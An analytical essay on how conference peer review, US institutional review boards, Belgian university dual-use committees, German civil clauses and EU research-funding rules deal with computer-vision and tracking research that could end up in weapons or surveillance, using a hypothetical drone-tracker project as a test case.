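ICML accepts papers about weapons, but it expects a "thoughtful discussion" of risk from authors whose application is directly connected to human rights issues, and gives weapons as its example. Authors should address risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data, but need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies, but the Act excludes military systems.

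Whether a drone strike is a speculative use of a tracker depends on how specifically one describes the use. A university group could foresee that armed forces would want to follow people and vehicles from the air, since Project Maven is a public example of military interest in drone footage, but it could hardly foresee that a particular company would put its network in a particular drone. ICML's wording allows both readings, and the author is the first to choose between them.

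There are good reasons for narrow rules. A ban on every method that might help a weapon would exclude much of computer vision, including software that stops cars from hitting pedestrians. Reviewers know about algorithms and have no special ability to predict who will buy a product. If they could reject papers over any imaginable harm, their decisions would probably depend on their politics. The current rules still let NeurIPS reject a project openly intended to kill. They are much less useful for a general method, because its authors can describe it accurately without mentioning weapons.

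Rejecting a paper denies its authors a prestigious publication but has limited effect on what the public can use. NeurIPS and CVPR both allow authors to post a paper online before or during review, and they can release their code at the same time. By the time an ethics reviewer comments, a company may already have downloaded the code.

The NeurIPS code also makes suggestions about release, which is closer to the point when a company obtains a network. It suggests that licences state what a model is for, and that researchers release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. These safeguards would still depend on researchers recognising that their tracker carries such a risk.

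### How many papers reviewers flag

NeurIPS (2022) reported 419 flagged papers in the main track that year. Reviewers had given no category of concern for 115 of them, so the organisers had to examine those by hand, and they found no apparent ethical problem in 103. About a quarter of the flagged papers were therefore false alarms, and there may have been more among the papers with a category.

NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers across its tracks, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 474, or 4.37%, in 2022. The organisers took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate would also fall if reviewers became less willing to flag papers. At ACL venues, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review.

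These totals do not separate weapons from other concerns, and there appears to be no published count of papers that a conference flagged or rejected because of a military use. The ACL recommends that its ethics committees record how many papers they review, accept conditionally and reject on ethical grounds. These records would also need to give the subject of each concern to show how many involved military use. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often NeurIPS has applied its rule on lethality. The rule may also discourage researchers from submitting weapons papers, and a count of flags would miss those papers.

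Reviewers can also fail to flag papers that they should. In 2022 the NeurIPS organisers searched the unflagged submissions for words related to difficult subjects, including "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "biometric data generation". Such a search finds only papers that use the expected words, so it could miss one titled "Robust small-object tracking in aerial video". The organisers can estimate the precision of reviewers' flags by checking them, but they cannot know the recall without reading the papers that nobody flagged.

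The number of submissions makes ethics review a large job. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the 2023 rate, the 2025 submissions would produce about 800 ethics flags. The ACL already complains that most flags lack a justification, and it asks reviewers not to overload the ethics reviewers with unnecessary ones.

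### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

The largest study of how published computer vision research leads to applications concerns surveillance, not weapons. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite work from CVPR. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

The researchers first closely read 100 papers from 2010 onwards, each paired with a patent from the same period that cited it. A team of six, including computer vision specialists and outsiders, recorded what kind of data each technology was meant to extract. They assigned each document to the most specific category that fit and settled disagreements by discussion.

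| What the document targets | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the human body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The study counts the first four categories, which make up 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, as technologies that extract data about humans. Its definition is broad enough to include software that reconstructs an office or a road from a photograph, even if nobody is in the picture. Counting only bodies and body parts lowers the figures to 71% and 65%.

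The sample also excludes papers that no patent had cited. These probably include much of the field's theoretical work, so the 90% is not an estimate for all of computer vision.

Kalluri and colleagues used a program to search every patent in the collection for indicator words. Before adopting a word, they read ten patents that contained it and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of the remaining words.

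The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The study compares eight years from each decade, leaving out 2018 and 2019 because patents usually take three or four years to follow a paper. In the earlier period, patents cited 664 papers, and surveillance patents cited half of these, or about 330. In the later period, patents cited 2,327 papers, and surveillance patents cited 79% of these, or about 1,840. Most of the rise came from the total number of cited papers, which multiplied by about 3.5. The rest came from the share cited by surveillance patents, which multiplied by 1.6.

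The list of indicator words includes "army", "combat", "enemy" and "military", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "purchase". A patent on controlling a television by gesture could count because it contains "hand", as could a missile-seeker patent that contains "military". The study reports no separate total for military patents, so readers cannot use the fivefold rise to estimate how much research ends up in weapons.

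A patent's citation of a paper is also weaker evidence than use of the paper's method. An inventor may cite a method to distinguish the invention from it, and many patents never lead to a product. The citation database that the researchers used also undercounts, missing about a fifth of the true links. Some military work leaves no public record. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that counts of published papers omit classified research and unpublished work in industry. Conference reviewers do not see that work either.

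The study is still informative about peer review because all 100 papers had passed it. Kalluri and colleagues recorded the uses and capabilities that the documents described, so they didn't have to guess what a hostile user might do. Data about people were normal in the field, and only 1% of the papers dealt exclusively with something else. A reviewer who sees mostly such papers has little reason to think that a method for finding people is unusual.

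### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues also found that many authors described people as objects. One paper defined "objects" to include both human body parts and the things people handle. Another, on a surveillance system, grouped people, animals and vehicles as moving objects. A third, on classifying objects, did not mention humans in its text, but tiny lettering in its first figure showed that the categories included "person", "people" and "person sitting". A fourth did not refer to people in its text or figures, but the images used to test its method showed pedestrians on a pavement.

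Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, argued in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that the field had adapted its language "to obfuscate the existence and extent of surveillance". Her colleague Myra Cheng called the usage dehumanising in an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. In her view, it helps researchers separate a method from its consequences for people. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri added that patent lawyers had deliberately established the convention that "object" can mean a human.

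"Object detection" is the standard name for finding anything in an image, including people. The general word is accurate because the same network can often detect both people and other things after training on different examples. Specialists know that "person" is one of the most common categories and would not assume that a paper on objects excludes people. This is a persuasive defence of the researchers' motives. The study documents how they write, but it does not show that they chose the word to hide anything.

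Whatever the motive for the wording, an ethics reviewer from another field, or an organiser searching for sensitive words, may find nothing in a paper about "objects" to suggest that it concerns people. A search for "target" would return many harmless papers, because tracking researchers use the word for whatever a tracker follows, including cells and footballers. Almost all papers on general trackers would be missed by a search for "weapon".

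Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. If a paper stated that it "tracks people from a drone", reviewers would immediately see the risk to privacy, but they would still have to work out for themselves that the method could be used in weapons.

### Military and surveillance companies as sponsors

Garcia and Katirai drew their list of 469 sponsors from 36 editions of CVPR and its two main counterparts, the International Conference on Computer Vision and the European Conference on Computer Vision. They reduced 1,402 sponsorship entries to 503 organisations by removing duplicates, then excluded universities, publishers and others that do not develop or use the technology.

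They first looked for ties on each sponsor's website, where a company might advertise products for defence or, less openly, for "smart cities". If they found none, they searched the web for the company's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance", and looked for reliable sources such as news reports. Finally, they compared the list with six databases of arms and surveillance companies.

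The 44% with ties consisted of 136 military sponsors (29%) and 70 surveillance sponsors (15%). A company with both kinds of business counted as military. One of the two researchers did most of the classification, and the other checked the surveillance labels. The paper does not describe a similar check of the military labels.

Each company also received a label for how open it was about its ties. "Overt" companies, such as Lockheed Martin and the drone maker Anduril, work mainly in these areas, while "transparent" ones advertise such uses alongside other products. About 30% of the sponsors with ties were "opaque", meaning that evidence of the ties came only from outside sources. Garcia and Katirai write that these companies hide their involvement. Some may, but a large company could also leave a small defence contract off its website because few of its customers would care.

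Sponsors with military ties made up more than 78% of the small group that supported CVPR from 2009 to 2011. Their number grew afterwards, but the number of sponsors with no known military ties grew faster. Surveillance companies appeared more often among the sponsors from about 2014, when deep learning was making face recognition much more accurate.

Sponsors occasionally shape research directly. At the 2020 European conference, a workshop competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli company that sells facial recognition for surveillance, labelled the images and paid for the prizes of €500 and €1,000. Garcia and Katirai argue that a company watching Arab communities has an obvious interest in software that recognises darker faces reliably. Reviewers who check for bias would welcome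 such software, but they can learn little from a fairness test about who will use it.

Their second case is humanitarian demining. In one project, researchers trained honeybees to gather near traces of explosives and used drones to find the clusters. In another, they created artificial microwave images to help software recognise buried mines. NATO's science programme supported the work. Landmines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, 90% of them civilians, so the work has a real humanitarian purpose. But an army could use similar methods to clear a path for an advance. The bee project also required software to find very small, fast-moving objects in drone video, and such software has many uses outside demining.

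The demining projects show that military sponsorship is a poor guide to a project's purpose. A reviewer who rejected all NATO-funded work would exclude them, and civilian funding does not prevent a general tracker from later guiding a weapon. Reviewers can learn more from what the funder asked for and who received the results.

Conference sponsorship is even further removed from individual papers. It can show that defence and surveillance companies take a sustained interest in the field and pay to recruit and display products at conferences, but not that they influenced which papers reviewers accepted. The sums are modest, with the European conference charging sponsors between £5,000 and £17,500 in 2020. A company can also read every paper and download the published code without sponsoring a conference.

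Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation, and that they relied mainly on English-language sources. They found military ties for 38% of American sponsors and 9% of Chinese ones, but the difference may partly reflect what each country's companies and journalists publish in English.

### How peer review treats the test project

The university group would probably submit its tracker to a computer vision conference. At CVPR, reviewers would judge whether the network improves on earlier trackers or offers a new idea, and whether the experiments support the claims. Because the group filmed people from a drone, it would also need ethics clearance or an explanation of how it protected the people filmed. The group could receive some credit for including a paragraph on military use, but reviewers should not reject the paper merely for omitting it.

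NeurIPS would require the checklist. The group might mention that others could misuse the network for surveillance, and a reviewer could reasonably accept this as adequate. Organisers who search for the word "surveillance" might also notice the paper, so a candid group could face more scrutiny than one that wrote only about objects. An ethics reviewer might then suggest a fuller discussion or a licence that states the intended use. The ban on lethality research would not apply, since the group's primary goal was a working tracker. At ICML, the group could argue that the strike drone was a speculative use of a general-purpose method, and most reviewers would probably agree.

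The company does not need to submit anything, and would presumably keep its steering software secret. If its engineers wrote a paper on hitting moving vehicles, NeurIPS might refuse it and ICML would expect a discussion of the risks. The engineers could then submit a paper that does not mention the drone's warhead and describes only how to keep a fast-approaching object in the centre of a camera's view.

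## University ethics committees

Researchers who film people for a CVPR paper may need clearance from a research ethics committee. The committee normally reviews a study before the researchers collect any data and, unlike a conference, can stop the work. But most of these committees exist to protect research participants, and a project on target recognition may have none. Universities that want to examine military uses need a different kind of committee or rule. The Flemish universities in Belgium have set up special committees, while some German universities have committed to purely civilian research.

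### The US Common Rule

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule protects people in research that the federal government conducts or supports. Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve it first. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text as of 4 June 2026, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information by interacting or intervening, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses.

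An engineer who trains a vehicle detector on satellite photographs has no human subjects and so no reason to contact a board. A researcher who films pedestrians from a drone may have no human subjects either. Behaviour is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, which is seldom true in a busy street. A person only a few pixels tall is also hard to identify. The regulation also exempts many studies that only observe public behaviour, including on video, if nobody can readily identify the people from the researchers' records.

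When a study needs approval, the board checks the risks to participants, their consent and privacy, and whether the researchers selected them fairly. It weighs the risks against any benefits to the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same provision, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks.

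The regulation's only example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and the provision does not mention weapons. Still, a drone strike that relies on a tracker published years earlier fits the description of a long-range effect well. A board can therefore count the value of better tracking in a study's favour but cannot count the later harm against it.

A good argument for the limit is that, without it, some board members could block a study of policing or drug use because it might lead to laws they oppose. Also, few board members are likely to know much about weapons.

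The regulation also excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions. These activities do not count as research, and each agency determines which of its activities qualify. Analysts who run detection software on live footage to find an enemy vehicle are carrying out an operation, so they don't need a board's approval. If a unit tried two versions of the software during a mission and recorded which worked better, the classification would be less clear, and the agency would decide whether this was research.

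The Federal Register (2017), which published the final regulation, reports that the government's proposal drew about 60 comments on this exclusion, a similar one for criminal justice, or both. Most commenters were opposed. They worried about the growing list of activities outside the regulation and about the protection of people in classified research. Several cited a 1997 memorandum in which President Clinton stated that classified research was subject to the Common Rule. Those in favour generally gave no reasons.

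Military research itself remains covered by the Common Rule. The Department of Defense's *Directorate of Human Research Protections (DOHRP)* lists the department's own copy of the rule among its governing documents. A separate Pentagon instruction, revised in July 2025, adds further requirements, according to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*. Suppose that researchers with army funding ask soldiers to pick out targets on a screen, with and without help from AI. The soldiers are human subjects, so a board would check that nobody had pressured them to volunteer and that their scores stayed confidential. The board would not consider the people whom soldiers might later find with the software, because those people are not subjects.

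SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also identify and try to reduce research risks to people who are not subjects. It accepts that boards could overreach, but argues that this does not justify ignoring bystanders, and notes that many boards already consider them. In a drone study, the recommendation would plausibly cover someone on the ground who might be hurt if the drone fell. It would be hard to extend to victims of a weapon later built using the research, as long as boards must disregard the long-range effects of applying knowledge.

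The Common Rule allows a university to add its own review. Officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. They can also consider military partnerships that would never reach a board because they have no human subjects. In 2024, for example, the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced a $1.25 billion computing centre. Joy Rohde argues in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (University of Michigan STPP, 2026) that the whole university should deliberate openly on the partnership because it affects research, teaching and the surrounding community.

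### KU Leuven's committee

The Flemish universities have added such reviews. According to Hasselt University's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security*, the university's other ethics committees focus on the treatment of research participants, while the newer committee handles questions outside their scope, including dual use and defence-related research.

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, has a committee on dual use, military use and misuse of research (EC DMM). *EC DMM*, a page from the university's hospital, UZ Leuven, describes the committee's remit as project proposals with potential risks of these three kinds and research that may be problematic for human rights. A proposal with a civil purpose can therefore fall within the remit because of how its results might be used.

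The committee considers the topic, the funder, the partners and the end user. Considering them together helps with projects that would look harmless if judged on only one. For example, a study of how to recognise vehicles in fog has an unremarkable topic and could have a civil funder, but if a partner made missiles, the committee would have reason to ask what that company wanted from the study. Conversely, a defence ministry might fund research on hearing loss. The committee's decision is binding on researchers.

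KU Leuven also bars research on weapons, but only if they are purely offensive. A new warhead might well fall under the ban, but a seeker that guides a missile to a moving object might not, because it could also guide an interceptor that protects a city. Perception software is even less likely to fall under it, since the same program can find tanks, stranded hikers or cattle. The ban resembles the NeurIPS rule on lethality, which also applies only when the harmful purpose dominates. At KU Leuven, however, the committee can still impose conditions on a project that the ban doesn't cover.

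From 2014 to 2020, the committee decided 141 applications, or about 20 a year:

| Decision | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without conditions | 97 | 69% |
| Approved with conditions | 38 | 27% |
| Refused | 6 | 4% |

A refusal rate of 4% could mean that the committee is lenient, since its members assess proposals from colleagues and a refusal may cost the university a grant. But the rate would also be low if researchers knew the rules and avoided proposals that were bound to fail. The six refusals do not include projects that researchers changed before applying because of the committee, such as one from which a professor dropped a missile company.

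The mix of applications also affects the approval rate. If a university requires review of all military-funded projects, its committee will see many with little potential for harm. Hasselt gives the example of a heat-resistant coating, which its researchers must submit for review if they want military funding. A committee could examine such projects carefully and still have good reason to approve nearly all of them.

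The conditions are the best sign that the committee does more than approve what it receives. It imposed them about six times as often as it refused approval, and it changed or stopped almost a third of the projects. The effect of the conditions depends on what they required. Removing a partner or keeping some results confidential could prevent a military use, but a promise to remain alert to misuse would probably change little. Judging the committee's strictness would require the text of its conditions, the number of applications that researchers withdrew, and some follow-up of the approved projects. The totals also do not show how many applications concerned tracking or targeting.

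These figures end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the rise in European defence spending that followed, so the committee's present workload may be quite different. KU Leuven's *Research Security, Dual Use Research and Human Rights* describes a move towards a single policy for managing risks from foreign interference, dual use and partners involved in serious human rights violations. Researchers may find a single policy easier to follow, but questions about partners, which staff can often answer from a sanctions list, might take up time the committee would otherwise have for assessing what the research could do.

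### Triggers at Hasselt, Antwerp and Brussels

Flemish universities differ in which projects they require researchers to submit to an ethics committee. At Hasselt, researchers answer questions about their partners, funder, research activity and end use, and a single "yes" triggers a review. Military funding or direct collaboration with a military partner requires a review, as does work in a "critical or sensitive technology area", even if everyone involved is a civilian. Researchers must also apply for review if third parties might misuse their results.

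Hasselt treats AI as a sensitive technology in its example of a traffic management project with a foreign university that has a defence laboratory on its site. In another example, researchers develop an implant for civilian rehabilitation, and a foreign military laboratory then expresses interest in adapting it. Review then becomes mandatory, although the researchers' aims have not changed.

Read literally, Hasselt's questions would send most AI research to the committee, because almost any useful AI method could be misused. A full review takes at least four weeks. Staff first check whether a project falls within the committee's scope, which presumably keeps the number of full reviews manageable. It also means that whoever does the first check may largely decide how ordinary-looking projects are handled.

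The University of Antwerp founded its Ethics Committee for Misuse, Human Rights and Security in May 2023. The committee's remit extends beyond the university's duty to report research that involves a defence body, to research whose results could have a military application. Researchers state on the university's *Application form for ethical clearance* whether they will use anything on the European military or dual-use lists, and whether a civilian design "will/could" be adapted for military purposes. The second question describes the test project almost exactly. But a researcher with a civil grant might never open the form, because the reporting duty would not apply.

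The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) also has a committee for dual use, military research and misuse. It evaluates work with military partners or funding, as well as research at risk of misuse, according to VUB's *Ethics and International Collaboration Procedure*. The procedure applies to international collaborations. Researchers and administrators judge whether a collaboration raises human rights concerns or has possible military applications, and ask for advice if it does or if they are unsure. A project without foreign partners falls outside this procedure, but projects involving dual-use technologies can receive the committee's approval, according to VUB's *Ethical Committees*.

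| University | Military funder or partner | Civil project with a possible military use | If the committee objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | Part of what the committee considers | Within the remit if the proposal has a potential dual-use or misuse risk | The decision is binding |
| Hasselt University | Review required | Review required for sensitive technology or a risk of misuse | The project cannot proceed in its current form |
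| University of Antwerp | Report required | Within the remit, but outside the duty to report defence-related research | The project may not start |
| VUB | Ethical evaluation | Within the remit, but the published procedure starts from international collaboration | The university signs no contracts for the project |

Of the four universities, only Hasselt has an explicit trigger that would almost certainly catch an AI project with a civil funder and no military partner. At the others, someone has to notice the possible military use and refer the project for review. VUB's sanction, refusing to sign a contract, works against collaborations but doesn't stop a researcher from posting code on a public website, which requires no contract.

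Civil funders can fill part of this gap. Applicants to FWO, the Research Foundation – Flanders, complete an ethics checklist modelled on the European Union's, with sections on military applications, misuse and AI. If they answer "yes" to a question marked with an asterisk, they must obtain approval from the relevant committee before starting that part of the work. The evaluation panel can also decide that a proposal needs ethical advice. FWO takes no ethical position and follows the local committee's decision. This kind of checklist prompts researchers to contact a committee on military research when they would not otherwise think to, but it still relies mainly on their own answers.

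Ethics committees count a project's civilian uses in its favour. The University of Antwerp conducts defence-related research only if it has potential civilian applications, and Hasselt's committee asks whether a defence project's civilian relevance is clear. Such a requirement excludes research with only military uses, but it does little to distinguish between tracking projects, because researchers can truthfully cite a civilian use for nearly all of them.

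### Civil clauses in Germany

A civil clause, or *Zivilklausel*, commits a university to research for civil and peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), by the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who support such clauses, traces them to the period after the Second World War, when many universities and research institutions wrote this commitment into their charters. The idea was especially compelling in Germany because of the memory of universities that had served Nazi military aims.

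A Flemish committee can approve a military project with conditions, while a strict civil clause excludes it from the start, so the university does not have to judge each weapon or customer. The clause also gives researchers a principle they can cite when a funder offers them money. A committee procedure is harder to cite because nobody knows its result in advance.

A clause still requires someone to decide what counts as civil. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, doubts that universities can do this consistently. In *Defence Research in European Universities* (2026), written for the League of European Research Universities, he points out that research on autonomous systems can serve civilian transport, healthcare robots and weapons guidance, and concludes that categorical bans become "incoherent" in such fields.

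That conclusion is too strong. A missile seeker is clearly military, so a university can refuse to build one without first settling whether a general method for recognising objects is military too. Rees himself accepts that export law draws precise and enforceable lines. His argument is more convincing for research that defence planners find useful but no control list names, which includes much of the work on perception and tracking.

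Rees also criticises rules based on the source of the money. A university might refuse a defence ministry's grant for a tracking study but accept a civil agency's grant for an identical one. If the researchers publish the results openly, armed forces can use them in either case. The funder can still matter, because a defence ministry may choose the problems, ask for secrecy or expect a follow-up project closer to a weapon. Refusing its money may therefore change the research even when it doesn't limit who can read the papers.

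Rees describes how a series of grants can begin with a civilian purpose and gradually acquire a military one, while the research questions remain similar. This change is difficult to detect for any committee that approves projects one at a time, because each step may look small enough to approve. A committee that compared the latest proposal with the first in the series would be more likely to notice it.

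Some disagreements would remain even if every proposal were clear. Rees contrasts universities that want "clean hands" and keep their distance from weapons with those that think scientists should take part in defence research and bring ethical scrutiny to it. In the same proposal for checking the behaviour of autonomous systems, the first might see complicity in building weapons and the second a duty to make them safer. Academic freedom also complicates the choice, particularly in Germany, where the constitution protects it and a university needs strong reasons to stop a professor from accepting a defence grant.

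### Changes since 2025

Support for civil clauses has weakened. Rees reports that several German universities have recently revisited or formally abandoned theirs under political pressure, and that others are debating what to do. The Science4Peace Forum paper from May 2025 was already a response to doubts about the clauses' relevance and scope. Swiss universities long avoided open involvement in defence research because of the country's neutrality, but Rees notes that the defence ministry is now expanding its work with them.

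Money is part of the explanation. Rees observes that European defence budgets are growing faster than civil research funding, which makes a refusal more expensive. *TU/e strengthens ties with Defense*, published by the university news site Cursor, reports that researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands submitted nine proposals to the European Defence Fund in 2025. *Flemish Government approves new arms trade decree*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the regional government of Flanders has approved a defence innovation strategy and a draft law to make legitimate arms trade easier. Both measures are likely to bring university ethics committees more work, though neither changes the universities' ethics rules.

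According to a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, three universities had decided over the previous year to limit collaboration with Israeli organisations and to screen their projects on ethical grounds. The question was about at least fifteen projects on technology that might be used on the battlefield, including drones. In Belgium, the Vlaams Vredesinstituut, which advises the Flemish Parliament on peace and arms policy, recommends in its *Advies over de uitdagingen voor het dualusebeleid* (2025) that the authorities encourage Flemish research institutions to set up or strengthen ethics committees.

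Universities can become more willing to do defence research and more careful about their partners at the same time. A university might drop its civil clause and accept funding from its own country's army, but still refuse to work with a foreign arms company. Neither change would make much difference to research on a general tracker with no military partner.

### How the committees treat the test project

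An American IRB would probably review the test project only if the group could identify the people it filmed. The board would then ask about privacy and perhaps consent, but it would have to disregard whether someone might later use the network in a weapon.

A German civil clause would also allow the group to proceed, since both its grant and its purpose are civil. At Antwerp, the group would have no duty to report defence-related research, and at VUB, the published procedure would apply only if the group had a foreign partner. KU Leuven's committee could review the project as potentially dual-use if the researchers or the funder's evaluation panel raised the issue. Hasselt would require the group to apply.

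If the project did reach one of these committees, its members would find a peaceful aim and obvious civilian uses, such as searching for missing people, so they seem unlikely to refuse it. They might add conditions, such as the access controls and end-user screening suggested on Antwerp's form. Either could make it harder for a weapons company to obtain the network, but neither is compatible with letting anyone download it from a public website. The committee would have to choose between openness, which other researchers need to check and build on the work, and restrictions to guard against a weapons company that might never seek the network.

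The group might compromise by publishing its method and results but giving the trained network only to people who state their purpose. A company could still train its own version from the paper, though this would take time and data. The committee could also require the group to return to it if a military organisation contacted them, as Hasselt already does. This would not help in the test project, because the company downloads the network two years later without contacting anyone.

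## European Union research and defence funds

The European Union funds civil and military research through separate programmes. Horizon Europe supports civil work at universities, research institutes and companies, while the European Defence Fund supports military research and development. Applicants to Horizon Europe must declare that their project is purely civil, and applicants to the Defence Fund go through an ethics procedure designed for military projects. In 2026 the EU opened part of Horizon Europe to defence companies, and it may open the whole programme to dual-use research in 2028.

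### The two funds

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) requires Horizon Europe research to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Commission's 2018 proposal was weaker, with a focus on civil uses that was not exclusive. The Parliament and the member states made the rule stricter during the negotiations. The Defence Fund requires an exclusive focus on defence.

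Horizon Europe has a budget of about €86.1 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion for the same period, two-thirds for development and one-third for research. The Defence Fund is legally part of Horizon Europe, but few of Horizon's rules apply to it. The regulation bans transfers between the two budgets, so the Commission cannot move money from civil to military research.

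The funds also have different rules for sharing results. Horizon Europe requires open access to publications. Participants in a Defence Fund research project write a special report on the results and their potential defence applications. National authorities may read the report, but may use it only for their armed forces and their security and intelligence services.

### The test of intended use

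Horizon Europe uses a project's aim to decide whether it is civil. The European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), a guidance note for applicants, rules out research "intended to be used in military applications". Project partners confirm their civil focus in a declaration on the application form, quoted in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog's *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024).

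In a 2024 white paper, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission accepted that Horizon projects could develop technologies with dual-use potential, for example in space, materials and digital technology, provided that the projects "target only civil applications". Horizon Europe should not fund a proposal that includes a defence application.

Suppose two groups propose to write the same software for tracking vehicles in fog. Both mention traffic control, but the second group also mentions military reconnaissance. Under the white paper's interpretation, only the first group is eligible. Applicants therefore have good reason to leave out military uses they can foresee, which leaves evaluators with less to examine.

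### Israeli companies in a civil programme

The rule has been most disputed over Israel, which takes part in Horizon Europe as an associated country. In January 2025, five members of the European Parliament's Left group asked the Commission about Horizon grants to Israeli defence companies. Their question, *Horizon Europe funds allocated to Israeli activities* (Clausen, Kyllönen and colleagues, 2025), named Israel Aerospace Industries, the country's largest aerospace and defence company, which had received money for projects that the members considered dual-use.

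The Commission has defended such grants. When campaigners sent a list of Israeli partners and projects they objected to, the research commissioner replied that ethics screening had found no activities beyond the required civil focus. *The EU Commissioner for Research denies any ethical or legal issues*, published by the pro-Palestinian campaign network ECCP, quotes the commissioner's letter.

Even if the commissioner is right about every project, that does not answer the campaigners' complaint. The civil rule applies to what a company does with the grant, so a missile manufacturer can run a genuine project on airliners, and its engineers keep what they learn. Project partners also agree among themselves how to share intellectual property and may later sell products based on the research, as a specialist in such projects explains in AURDIP's *EU-Israel scientific collaborations face criticism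 over potential military use*, an article that a campaign group of academics republished.

In the same article, members of the Left group call on the Commission to refuse all funding for dual-use research. Christian Ehler, who led the Parliament's work on Horizon, objects that excluding any technology with a possible military use, or any organisation with links to an army, would severely limit civilian research in Europe. This is a strong argument against excluding projects because of their possible uses, but it does not show that checking their stated aims is enough. The Commission could, for instance, ask applicants about foreseeable military uses without rejecting everyone who names one.

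On 28 July 2025 the Commission proposed to exclude Israeli organisations from the Accelerator, a Horizon Europe scheme for start-ups. Israeli universities could have continued in collaborative research. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes partial suspension of Israel's association to Horizon Europe* (2025) attributes the proposal to a review of Israel's obligations under its association agreement with the EU, not to a finding that any start-up had broken the civil rule. Cogeril's *Israeli participation in Horizon Europe halved between 2021 and 2025* reports that opposition from some member states, most notably Germany, prevented the suspension.

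### Defence money from the European Innovation Council

The Accelerator belongs to the European Innovation Council (EIC), which gives grants to young companies and buys shares in them when their technology is too risky for most private investors. The Commission had noted in its white paper that the civil rule kept defence companies out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, adopted in December 2025, created two exceptions for the EIC. The Accelerator may now support technology with potential dual-use applications if the project also advances civilian use, and the EIC may invest in critical defence technologies. The EIC is required to encourage innovations with dual-use potential only "where appropriate".

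The legislators cited Russia's war against Ukraine and the need to prepare Europe's defences. They argued that small defence companies find it harder to raise money than small companies in other sectors, and that the Defence Fund could not help them quickly enough or on a large enough scale. They described the change as a targeted exception within the current EU budget, which ends in 2027, and required the Commission to monitor its use.

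The Commission opened the European Innovation Council (EIC) to dual-use and defence companies on 17 June 2026 by amending the EIC's work programme. Companies with dual-use products can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million (European Innovation Council, 2026). A separate call offers €100 million to companies expanding production of critical defence technologies, including drones and missile defence. Applications closed on 28 October, and the EIC expects results in early 2027. No EU programme had previously bought shares in defence companies directly. According to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*, no Horizon Europe scheme had funded defence before either.

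The EIC uses "dual-use" more narrowly than most research policies. *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a guide for applicants on the Danish agency site ufsn.dk, explains that a company must have a credible market among both civilian and defence customers. A technology that only has the potential for both uses does not qualify. Applicants therefore now have to show that military customers exist, whereas mentioning one would previously have ended an application.

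### The plan for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to go much further in the next programme. On 17 July 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, announced that Horizon would be "open to dual use by default", ending a restriction that had lasted about 40 years. Science|Business' *Support for bottom-up research will remain strong* reports that she considered the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial" and thought Europe should not neglect research that might make its people safer. The Commission also proposed nearly doubling the budget, to €175 billion.

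Research ministers supported dual-use projects in Horizon Europe in September 2025, with conditions. According to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*, Estonia's Kristina Kallas warned against adding a defence research gap to Europe's existing innovation gap. Slovakia's Ján Hrinko asked for strong ethical guidelines and better protection of research data. Romania's Andrei Alexandru wanted contracts to state who was responsible for export licences, and Austria's Eva-Maria Holzleitner wanted the programme to include research on preventing conflict. Most of the other conditions concerned secrecy and foreign partners.

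The Parliament was more divided. Eszter Lakos, a member of the centre-right European People's Party, called dual use an "imperative", Science|Business reported. René Repasi, a German Socialist, questioned whether a larger budget was such a great gift if it came with limits on how researchers work, according to Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*.

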